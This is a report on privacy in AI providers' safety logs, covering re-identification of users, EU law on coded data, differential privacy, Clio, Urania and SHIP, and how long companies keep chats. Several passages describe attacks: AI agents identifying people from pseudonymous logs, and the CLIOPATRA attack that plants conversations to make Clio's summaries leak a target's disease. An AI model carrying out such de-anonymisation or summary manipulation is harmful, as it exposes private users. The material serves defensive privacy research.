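A hospital can apply a fixed list without a statistician, and an auditor can check the result. The list also targets combinations known to identify people. Wen and Li cite an estimate by Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, that postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to identify about 87% of Americans.

The list works much less well for conversations, because people can mention anything in them. For the teacher in the example, Safe Harbor would remove the suburb and the city but leave her job, the choir and the marathon she ran. In a state of 10 million people, about 20 would fit those three facts if the shares were the same as in her city. That is a real improvement, but a month of chats could easily contain two more facts, each true of one person in 20, which would bring the expected number back down to 0.05.

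Safe Harbor also removes information that safety staff need. Epstein Becker Green's *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI* notes that losing dates can make health records less useful for research. Similarly, safety staff could not tell whether a user's threats became more specific over several weeks if the logs kept only the year.

Expert Determination is a better model. A qualified person has to find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the methods and results. JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance* adds that the expert considers what an anticipated recipient could do with the data and other reasonably available information. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) describes a final step in which the expert tests the result to confirm that the risk is very small. The rule doesn't define "very small" numerically, so two experts could reach different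 conclusions about the same log. An expert who had never tried an AI agent would probably underestimate how much information is now reasonably available.

### When coded data are personal data in the EU

European data protection law applies only to personal data, so companies have an incentive to argue that coded records are anonymous. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified when coded records count as personal data in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, then passed comments to an outside firm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told them about the transfer.

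According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because the comments expressed personal opinions. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that whether coded data are personal for a recipient depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. A file that is personal data for the organisation holding the key to the codes can therefore be anonymous for a firm without the key.

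The case concerned the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way. An AI provider that keeps the key to its codes cannot treat its log as anonymous. It would also struggle to argue that the log is anonymous for outside researchers if they could name some of the users with a few dollars' worth of web searches.

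The ruling also limits what a provider can gain from that argument. An organisation that collects people's data has a duty to tell them who will receive it, and the court judged this duty from that organisation's viewpoint at the time of collection. A provider that plans to share coded conversations therefore has to say so in its notice, even if the recipients could never identify anyone.

### A test to run before sharing a log

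A provider can test how easily its users can be identified from pseudonymous logs by paying people to try. It should use only volunteers' logs, because identifying anyone else would be the kind of breach it is trying to prevent. If 1,000 users volunteer, for example, the provider prepares their records exactly as it would for the real recipients, with the same codes, edits and number of months.

The team that tries to identify the volunteers should be independent of the staff who prepared the records. It should use several of the strongest AI agents available, including models that anyone can download, because an attacker can run those without the developer's safeguards. It should also include a few people who know some of the volunteers, since a relative can recognise a story that would not turn up in an online search.

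The attackers get all the outside data the real recipients could get, such as the open web, professional directories and commercial marketing lists. If the recipients are staff who can open named accounts, the attackers get named accounts too, but the provider should withhold those of half the volunteers so that the attackers also have to recognise when there is no match, as Pham and colleagues' attack did.

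The provider measures the attackers' success by person, because one identified conversation exposes everything else under the same code. It counts a volunteer as identified if any attacker confidently gives the right name in any attempt. It separately counts wrong names, which can harm people who aren't in the log, and correct names for third parties, such as the boy in Leeds. It should also report results by occupation, since the average could be low even if the rate among professors is high.

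**What result forbids release.** If the attackers identify none of 1,000 representative volunteers, the true identification rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would be 3,000 people in a log covering a million. The limits in the table are a matter of judgement, and they are stricter where the provider has less control over what happens to the log afterwards.

| Who would receive the records | Highest acceptable rate, at 95% confidence | Identified volunteers, out of 1,000, that forbid release |
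|---|---|---|
| Staff who study failures | 1% | 5 or more |
| Outside researchers under contract | 0.5% | 2 or more |
| The public | No identification in the test | 1 or more |

Volunteers may be more careful about what they type than other users, or have less to hide, so even a good result may understate the risk of identification. The test also does not measure the risk from recipients it did not simulate, such as the parties to a lawsuit in which a court orders disclosure.

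A passing result should no longer count once much stronger models appear. On Wen and Li's 143 unedited transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. If only staff and contracted researchers have access to a log, the provider can repeat the test and withdraw their access if the log fails. It cannot withdraw a public file, and people will be able to use every later model to try to identify users in it, so even a perfect score is weak support for publishing raw conversations.

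If the attackers identify people in the log, the best remedy depends on how they did it. If they used named accounts, the provider can stop the researchers from opening those accounts. If they combined facts from several weeks, the provider can give each conversation its own code, but this hides how a user's behaviour changes. After making the fix, the provider should run the test again with new volunteers. If the attackers still succeed, it can release counts instead of conversations, though published summaries can also reveal people's identities.

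## Counting incidents and trends without exposing individuals

A provider that can't safely share its conversations may still be able to share counts of them. Counts are also enough for some of the provider's own safety work, since staff don't need anyone's name to notice that one kind of fraud has doubled in a week. Health agencies have watched for outbreaks this way for decades.

### How health agencies watch for outbreaks

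Syndromic surveillance means watching counts of symptoms for unusual rises before anybody has a diagnosis. Suppose a city's emergency departments normally see about 40 people a day with severe vomiting, and one day they see 65. Laboratories may need days to identify the cause, but the health department can start looking for it that evening.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the National Syndromic Surveillance Program (NSSP) with state and local health departments. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85% of the country's emergency departments contribute data, often within 24 hours of a patient's visit, and the program receives more than 10 million electronic messages a day.

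CDC's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2023) lists what a record typically holds: the hospital, the time of the visit, the patient's month and year of birth, gender, race and symptoms, any tests, and medical notes. Names, addresses, full birth dates and medical record numbers must be left out. Before sending the data, the contributing health agency turns the record number and the month and year of birth into a code, so that analysts can tell which messages concern the same visit. CDC scans the data every week for forbidden details. If it finds any, it deletes those records and blocks the hospital that sent them until somebody fixes the problem.

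A simple alarm compares today's count with counts from recent weeks. If the usual number of vomiting cases is 40 a day with a standard deviation of 6, then 65 is about four standard deviations above normal. Many systems would raise an alarm at three. But an agency that watched 5,000 combinations of symptom and place would get about seven alarms a day by chance at that threshold, if the counts follow a normal distribution. Most alarms therefore need only a quick look, not a full investigation.

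CDC can't look up the patients whose visits triggered an alarm, because it doesn't have their names. The record identifies the hospital and the time, so the local health department can ask the hospital about those visits. The hospital can identify a patient if somebody needs to speak to them. Everyone else who went to an emergency department that day remains unnamed in CDC's data.

CDC probably goes too far in saying that the system cannot identify individuals. The notes are free text, so a note about an unusual injury at a known hospital on a known evening could identify the patient to anyone who had read the local news. CDC calls the notes the "life blood of syndromic surveillance" in its assessment, and keeps them because analysts can search them for complaints that no existing category covers.

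### The same two stages for AI misuse

This two-stage design is the best candidate for an AI provider to copy. Software would reduce each flagged conversation to a short coded record, and analysts would watch the counts. No one would go back to the conversations unless the counts set off an alarm.

| | NSSP record | Record for counting AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Symptoms, tests and medical notes | A category from a fixed list |
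| When and where | Time of visit; hospital | Hour; country; the provider's own product or a developer's app |
| About the person | Month and year of birth, gender, race | Nothing |
| Left out | Name, address, full birth date, record number | Name, email address, IP address, account number, the conversation |
| Way back | The hospital, and a code made by the contributor | A random code that a few authorised staff can match to the conversation |

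Suppose a provider counts conversations that a classifier flags because someone may want to impersonate a bank. There are usually about 200 a day, with a standard deviation of 20, and one Tuesday there are 340. The analysts see that almost all of the increase is in Portuguese and comes through one developer's app. They first check whether the classifier changed on Monday, since a new version could produce the same rise without any change in what people asked.

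If it didn't, an authorised reviewer opens 30 of the conversations, with the account details removed. They might be exercises from a bank's fraud-awareness course, in which case the inquiry ends without anyone identifying a user. If they are scripts meant to defraud pensioners, staff can check whether one actor controls the accounts involved, linking only those accounts. The provider may hold only safety identifiers for people who use the app, so it would have to ask the developer who they are, much as a health department asks a hospital to identify a patient.

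The separation between counts and names is weaker for the provider's own account holders than in the NSSP. CDC and the hospital are different organisations, but the provider holds both the counts and the names, and only its internal rules keep them apart.

Fraudsters, unlike patients, will also reword their requests once they learn what the classifier looks for, so the count will fall while the fraud continues. A falling count is therefore weaker evidence that fraud has decreased than a rising count is that it has increased. This method would not have found Van Rootselaar, because one more conversation about violence doesn't produce an unusual total.

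### Why hiding small numbers doesn't always work

Counts can expose people too, if they are small enough. Suppose a company reports how many pupils in a district discussed self-harm with its tutoring chatbot last term. The total is 57, with 50 at the large school in town and 7 at a village school where only nine pupils use the chatbot. Any parent who saw the village school's count would have good reason to think it included their neighbour's child.

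The usual remedy is small-cell suppression, which means withholding any count below a minimum, often around 10. The company publishes the total of 57 and the town school's 50, and leaves the village school blank. But readers can subtract 50 from 57 to find the village school's count of 7.

The company could also withhold a second number. If three schools had 30, 20 and 7 pupils, it could publish the total and the 30, and readers would learn only that the other two schools had 27 between them. But the head teacher of the school with 20 may know her own figure and could subtract it from 27 to get the 7. Whether suppression works depends on what readers already know and on everything else the company has published, including last term's report.

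Anthropic has the same problem with summaries of Claude's use. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which users showed "low" frustration in 70% and "medium" in 29%. Readers can work out that the remaining conversation was "high", even if the company suppressed that figure. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or small group. That is reasonable for a random sample of users worldwide, where nobody knows who the hundredth person is, but it would be a poor rule for the village school.

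### What differential privacy promises

Subtracting one published figure from another can reveal information about one person. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to every published figure. This limits how much any one person's data can change the result, whatever else a reader knows.

Take two datasets that are identical except that one person's record is in the first and missing from the second. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair *D* and *D′* and every set of possible results *S*,

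Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A small ε (epsilon) means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, including somebody's record makes any result at most 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1, the limit is 2.7 times. Some methods add a small allowance, δ (delta), for the chance that this limit fails.

When each person adds at most one to a count, the standard method adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The probability density of the noisy count peaks at the true count, and at a distance *x* from the peak it is proportional to e^(−ε*x*). Adding or removing one person moves the peak by at most one, which changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

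The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε regardless of the size of the count, so at ε = 1 the typical error is about 1.4.

| True count | Typical error at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.4 (0.035%) | 14 (0.35%) |
| 400 | 1.4 (0.35%) | 14 (3.5%) |
| 4 | 1.4 (35%) | 14 (350%) |

The error would be negligible in a count of 4,000 fraud cases, even at ε = 0.1. But a true count of 4 could easily be published as 2 or 6 at ε = 1, and at ε = 0.1 the published count would be almost meaningless.

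Several releases about the same people weaken the protection, because their ε values add up. If a provider published the same count 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 1, a reader could average the results and get within about 0.14 of the truth. The tutoring company has a mild version of this problem because it counts each pupil twice, once in the district's total and once in a school's. To keep ε at 1 overall, it could use ε = 0.5 for each set of counts, which doubles the noise. Subtracting the town school's count from the district's total would then give 7, plus or minus about 4.

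The amount of noise needed also depends on the limit of one per person. If the company counted conversations and a pupil could have 20 of them, the noise would have to be 20 times as large to give that pupil the same protection. It is usually better to count people, or to cap how many conversations each person can add.

#### Why it doesn't suit rare catastrophes

Suppose a provider wants to know whether anyone used its model this month to plan an attack with a biological weapon. The count should be zero, and a change to one would be an emergency. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the published number would be 1 or higher in half of the months with a single case, but also in 18% of the months with none. The first rate is 2.7 times the second, the most that ε = 1 allows. A better algorithm can't fix this, because differential privacy guarantees that nobody can reliably tell whether one person's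 record is in the data, and that is what the provider needs to know here.

Differential privacy therefore suits trends a provider shares with others. Staff who watch for alarms should work from exact counts, and even a single grave case has to reach a person who can read it.

### How Clio summarises conversations

Fixed categories also have a weakness, because nobody can count a kind of misuse that isn't on the list yet. CDC's analysts search the notes for new complaints. Anthropic built Clio, a system that uses Claude to find patterns in conversations without deciding in advance what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

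1. Claude reads each conversation and extracts its main features, such as the language and the task, leaving out private details. For the mother in Leeds, the task might be "identify pills and judge a dangerous dose".
2. Software turns each task description into an embedding and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that sorts items around a chosen number of centres.
3. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or conversations.
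4. Claude reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Claude checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to more specific groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

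To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers also traced private information through an analysis of 5,000 real conversations and found none in the final groups. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but nobody in the test was trying to defeat the system.

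#### Clio's safety runs work differently

Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, with the minimum group size and the final privacy check switched off. Authorised staff can then trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that the system gives employees no access to raw conversations, but readers could easily miss that this describes its use for aggregate research.

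Clio's safety runs are close to the two-stage design. In one, Clio grouped conversations from many accounts that all asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio, which compares meanings, found some abuse that text-matching software would have missed. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a Clio group alone.

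Clio also helped staff find mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers. Staff compared how often a classifier flagged each group of conversations with how worrying Claude judged those conversations to be. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and *Dungeons & Dragons* players who discussed how much damage their characters could do. Staff can fix errors like these without knowing who the users are, and doing so would spare some innocent users a review.

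Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". It finds what many conversations have in common, so a single extreme case will usually disappear into a larger group.

#### Groups are poor counts

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the summaries and figures. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) adds that when a study finds misuse, the company passes the aggregated results to its safety staff.

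The appendix warns researchers not to use a group's size to measure how common something is. Two runs on the same conversations produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. The instructions also encourage Claude to describe harm clearly, so ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation without allowing the answer "nothing", Claude will find something wrong in all of them.

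Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and Clio's groups to learn what those categories contain. An AI provider could also use the groups to update the categories. If staff found a new kind of fraud in Clio's groups in March, they could add it as a category and count it from April.

### An attack on the summaries

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested whether an outsider could extract private information from Clio's summaries. In their scenario, the attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and one symptom, and plants conversations that influence how Clio summarises that person's chat. They tested this on their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using public conversations to which they added artificial medical chats.

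The attack recovered the patient's disease from up to 65% of these chats, and the answers it gave were nearly always right. The 65% came from a version that ran on Qwen, a family of openly available models. The figure was 17% with Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions. Success also fell as the number of conversations grew. Among 100,000 conversations, the version with Claude exposed 2% of the targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

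Two per cent is still too many for a system meant to reveal nobody. The final privacy check did not flag any of the 163 summaries from which the attack had recovered a disease, across all four families of models tested. It often treated age, gender and a common illness as non-identifying because none of them identifies a person alone, although the combination can. Masking names in raw conversations fails for a similar reason, since the details that remain can together identify someone.

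#### Anthropic's reply

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In its August appendix, the company argues that the attack is impractical because attackers would have to plant conversations without knowing when a study would take place or what it would be about. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a group of their own, and get past staff who read every summary before release.

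Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the published summaries. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

Annamalai and colleagues are not persuaded. The Imperial team worked only from what Anthropic had published, so its test provides little evidence about planted conversations. As more outside researchers join the programme, more people will know a study's design in advance, and some of them or their acquaintances could use that knowledge. Planting conversations in bulk is also realistic, as the distillation campaigns against Claude showed.

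Anthropic has the stronger argument when a stranger attacks a single study. If the study samples one conversation in 100, there is a 99% chance that the victim's chat isn't in it, and then no attack can work. But an attacker who is willing to expose any one of a thousand people has much better odds, and a regular programme of studies gives them many attempts. Anthropic's defence also depends on keeping each study's timing and questions secret, although under its own threat model no part of a study's configuration is secret.

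Kairouz works at Google and helped develop Urania, a system with formal privacy protection that competes with Clio, so he has a stake in the result. But readers don't have to trust Google, because other researchers can build a copy of Clio and repeat the experiment.

### What a formal guarantee costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds a simplified Clio with differential privacy. It adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups of conversations and when it counts the conversations in each group, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too small. For each sampled conversation, an AI model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords alone.

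That last step is the important one because the model that writes the summary never sees a conversation, so it can't repeat a private detail even if someone manipulates it. The guarantee comes from the noise and would hold even if the models made mistakes, whereas Clio relies on Claude to omit private details.

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of their simplified Clio. As they tightened the protection from a total ε of 17 to 5, the overlap in topics fell from 0.723 to 0.078, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even ε = 5 is a weak formal guarantee, since one conversation could make some results about 148 times as likely. An AI judge preferred the remaining summaries to the unprotected ones in 62–70% of cases, although it gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. Most of the loss was in the topics Urania no longer covered, and it is most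 likely to drop small ones.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with ε set at 25, which gives much weaker protection than they would recommend. When the copies ran on Claude models, 48% of the attack's confident guesses about diseases were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. An attacker who is wrong about half the time can still do harm, but has far less reason to trust any one guess.

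#### Better results from narrower questions

Some of the lost quality comes from asking for more information than is needed. In *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), analysts write down their questions first, much as safety staff should before linking records. The system then chooses the features needed to answer them, sorts the conversations into categories, and publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. With ε = 1, an AI agent that saw only the published results correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a public set of chatbot conversations, compared with 6% when it used Urania's results. The comparison favours SHIP because it was designed for questions of this kind, while Urania was designed for open exploration.

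SHIP works especially poorly for rare categories. It can publish a category found in the data only if enough conversations belong to it, since a category with one member would reveal that member. It also uses an AI model to suggest other categories that such data would probably contain. This helps with known rare things, such as an uncommon disease, but it won't help much with a new form of misuse, which is rare at first and which the model is unlikely to suggest. SHIP also performed poorly on long conversations that moved through several topics, so it would be a poor way to study users who approach a dangerous request step by step.

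Google has since used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images, without anyone reading a prompt or looking at a picture. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. They could protect privacy this strongly because they had millions of conversations and mostly asked simple questions, such as whether a request mentioned people. Nearly 80% of the conversations about social-media trends mentioned people. The noise prevented them from precisely comparing the length and wording of prompts between categories.

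The privacy guarantees in both this study and the original Urania cover a single conversation, but many people have more than one. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, ε could be as high as 50 × 0.04 = 2, which allows a factor of 7.4. That is still respectable protection, but at the ε of 5 in Liu and colleagues' strictest test, the same person would have almost no formal protection. A provider that publishes figures on misuse should protect each account as a whole, especially because the people it most wants to count may have hundreds of conversations.

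An AI company could publish the number of accounts it banned each quarter under a dozen fixed headings, counting each account only once and adding noise at ε = 1. The figures for fraud and spam would be almost exact. For the most serious categories, where the true number may be one or two, it should instead publish a description of each incident. Health departments do the same when they announce a state's first case of a rare infection, describing the illness and its likely source but leaving out the patient's name and town.

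## Controlling access, retention and later uses

A provider can publish only carefully compiled counts and still hold every conversation used to produce them. As long as those conversations exist, an advertiser, a detective or a lawyer may want to use them for something else. European data protection law tries to prevent this with purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation that collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. US federal law has no such general rule, so what a company may later do with the data depends largely on what it promised.

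### Location data that left the advertising trade

When someone opens a free app, the app may auction its advertising space in a fraction of a second. Every bidder, including those that lose, receives a description of the person, which can include the phone's advertising ID and exact location.

The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a data broker, kept information from auctions it had lost. The exchanges' terms prohibited this, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The law firm Davis+Gilbert says Mobilewalla allegedly kept auction data indefinitely. An exchange can't see what a losing bidder stores, even when its terms prohibit storing it. The FTC announced that, under a final order from January 2025, Mobilewalla may collect data from auctions only to take part in them.

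Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel took location data from apps and advertising markets and sold it to police forces and other government agencies, The Record reported. The FTC (2025) alleged that the companies had not verified people's consent, and that Gravy sold lists of people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship. The order against them became final in January 2025. It bars them from selling sensitive location data but makes an exception for some national security and law enforcement uses, so some of the uses furthest from advertising can continue. Gravy reportedly suffered a data breach days before the order became final, according to the law firm Hunton, and the order cannot recover any data copied in that breach.

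The FTC sued a third broker, Kochava, in August 2022 and filed a proposed settlement on 4 May 2026. Kochava had allegedly linked people's names, home addresses and phone numbers to their precise movements (Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026)). The settlement requires the company to get express consent before it sells sensitive location data, and the buyer may use the data only for a service the consumer asked for. The regulation blog Notice & Comment points out that consent obtained through a manipulative screen doesn't count. Kochava must also delete data on a schedule and tell the FTC when a customer shares location data in breach of its contract. The order becomes binding when a federal judge signs it. Even if the judge signed it immediately, the data would have been on sale for nearly four years after the FTC sued.

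### Two health cases

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace the contacts of people with COVID-19. Phones and small tokens exchanged Bluetooth signals, and a minister assured the public that the data was only for contact tracing. By January 2021, more than three-quarters of residents had joined. That month, another minister told parliament that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under the ordinary criminal procedure code, and the government then disclosed that police had already done so in a murder case.

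The police power existed before the app, and the minister who gave the assurance said he had not thought of it. Within weeks, Parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime and made other uses an offence. The government shut the system down in 2023 and deleted the identifiable data, except for the records in the murder case.

In the American case, the CDC paid $420,000 in 2021 for a year's access to location data from SafeGraph, a company that collected it from phone apps. The data covered at least 20 million devices and came as counts of visits to places rather than a list of named people. The CDC gave COVID-19 as its reason for buying the data, but internal documents that the news site Motherboard obtained in 2022 listed 21 possible uses, some unrelated to the pandemic. The licence has since run out. If the agency had collected the same data itself,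 it would have had to explain publicly why it needed to track so many phones.

### Three later uses of ChatGPT conversations

#### Evidence in a copyright case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they sought ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. A later order in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) records that OpenAI had objected that it was already keeping "tens of billions" of other conversations. The duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI said in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it was still storing some data from April to September of that year, which only a small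 legal and security team could open.

Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI had drawn them at random from two years of consumer chats, leaving out business customers and customers of the API, which lets other companies' software use the models (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Judge Sidney Stein rejected that offer and the company's privacy argument in January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

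OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and in January the company produced a version with fewer redactions. These details come from a July 2026 motion asking the court to punish OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), so they are one side's selection. The publishers accuse the company of deleting billions of conversations it should have kept and of concealing that it could search its logs. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. In early November the wider case was awaiting summary judgment, a decision without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

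According to the sanctions motion, the News Plaintiffs learned that OpenAI held another 78 million de-identified conversations. Deleting a chat would not necessarily remove such a copy. In *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises to delete chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Since ordinary details in a conversation can identify its author, a deletion schedule has to cover these copies too.

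#### Contractors who rate replies

In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, for example for flattery. The contractors don't see usernames. But according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include past uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives. Software removes personal details first, but OpenAI acknowledges that the software can miss some.

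This is product improvement, which OpenAI's privacy policy lists as a purpose, so it isn't a clear case of data being used beyond its original purpose. The complaint is about whether OpenAI told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it had done so, and pointed to a help page only after he had published. Two users have since filed a proposed class action (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

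#### Advertising

OpenAI now personalises adverts for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. Under its US policy of May 2026, OpenAI may also receive information from advertisers about what these users buy, to measure whether the adverts worked. This requires matching buyers with ChatGPT accounts, as device graphs do for other advertisers.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI uses safety scores to choose adverts. But a self-harm score would be valuable to an advertiser that sells online counselling, and OpenAI now runs both the safety and advertising systems. The policy gives protection against fraud and abuse as the reason for keeping a banned user's data, but giving a reason protects users less than banning other uses would. A provider with an advertising business should make it technically impossible for the advertising software to read the safety log, and let an outside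 auditor test that.

### What three companies keep

Deletion is the simplest protection against later uses. The table gives OpenAI's terms as of 2026 and Anthropic's and Google's as of late 2025. Anthropic and Google may have changed theirs since.

| | Ordinary consumer chats | Flagged or reviewed chats | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer for banned content and accounts, with no stated limit | Company administrators set the period; API logs 30 days, or no content for approved customers |
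| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the user allows training | Text up to two years; classifier scores up to seven | API data usually 30 days; no storage under some agreements |
| Google | 18 months by default, or 3 or 36 if the user chooses; 72 hours with saved activity off | Up to three years for chats that people reviewed, even if the user deletes them | Company administrators set the period; paid API data 55 days for abuse monitoring |

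The familiar 30-day figure is therefore misleading for consumers. A chat can stay on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers for years if the user never deletes it, and 30 days is only how long the company takes to remove a chat after the user deletes it. Business customers often get real limits because they can negotiate. At OpenAI they can apply for zero data retention, or for an arrangement that keeps their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs, with rare exceptions for images and files. OpenAI must approve either one, and the customer takes on responsibility for its users' behaviour.

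A stored chat may also be hard to search. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. The company told the court that retrieving compressed conversations in bulk would be slow and expensive. The plaintiffs dispute how hard it was, but a safety investigator who needs an answer quickly could have the same problem. A provider may therefore take on the privacy risk of keeping old records without getting much safety benefit from them.

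### A 30-day limit and a 90-day pattern

Suppose a man preparing to stalk his former partner asks a chatbot nine questions, one every ten days. On day 1 he asks how to find out who owns a car, and on day 11 he asks when a certain gym closes. Each question could be innocent, so a reviewer would need to see most of them together to understand what he was doing. But a provider that deletes all text after 30 days never has more than three at a time.

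The provider could keep everybody's text for 90 days instead of 30. With a million conversations a day, it would store 90 million at a time instead of 30 million, and a thief or a court could obtain the extra 60 million.

Keeping classifier scores after deleting the text intrudes less on privacy than keeping the text too. Suppose the classifier gives each of one user's questions a moderate score for "tracking a person", too low to send it to a reviewer. Suppose also that an ordinary user gets such a score about once in 15 months, or 0.2 times in 90 days. If ordinary scores arrive at random (a Poisson distribution), the provider can calculate how many of a million innocent users each rule would flag by chance.

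| Rule | How long the provider must keep scores | Innocent users caught in 90 days, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a 30-day period | 30 days | About 140 |
| Five scores in 90 days | 90 days | About 2 |

Both rules would catch the man. The longer record lets the provider set a higher bar, so it troubles far fewer other people.

The two rules work well together. At the end of each 30-day period, software seals a copy of the recent text of any account with three scores, without anyone reading it. The man's first three questions are still in the log on day 30, so the sealed copy includes them. By day 60 he has six scores, and a reviewer opens the sealed text. If it isn't conclusive, the reviewer can keep the copy sealed and look again at the end of the third month. The provider still deletes everyone else's text after 30 days, and deletes a sealed copy if the account never reaches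 five scores.

Real scores don't occur at random. A private investigator may generate five in an afternoon, and so may a woman who thinks her former partner has hidden a tracker in her car. The number of false alarms would be much higher than two, and many would involve victims of the behavior the provider is trying to detect. A person should therefore read the text before anyone restricts an account.

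Keeping classifier scores can also harm users. Anthropic keeps them for up to seven years, which is a long time to hold a record linking someone with self-harm based on a program's guess. Once the text has been deleted, neither the user nor a reviewer can show that the guess was wrong, and a better classifier can't correct it. The provider should store the classifier's version with each score and never ban anyone on old scores alone. A year would have been long enough in the Tumbler Ridge case, and Anthropic should justify its longer limit, which its published terms don't do.

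### Controls that health researchers use

A provider has to keep some records for a while, so it also needs rules about who may use them. Health and statistical agencies have four arrangements that an AI company could adapt.

#### The Five Safes

Britain's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes in the early 2000s to decide when researchers could use confidential records. Its secure research service still uses the framework, and statistical agencies in Australia and New Zealand have adopted it. Strength under one of the five headings can make up for weakness under another, so highly revealing data may be acceptable in a locked room.

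| Question | What an AI company would do | What outside investigators would do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects: is this a proper use? | Let a panel that includes outsiders approve each study | Submit a written question and explain the public benefit |
| Safe people: will the users follow the rules? | Train and accredit them, including its own staff | Pass the training and accept a ban for misconduct |
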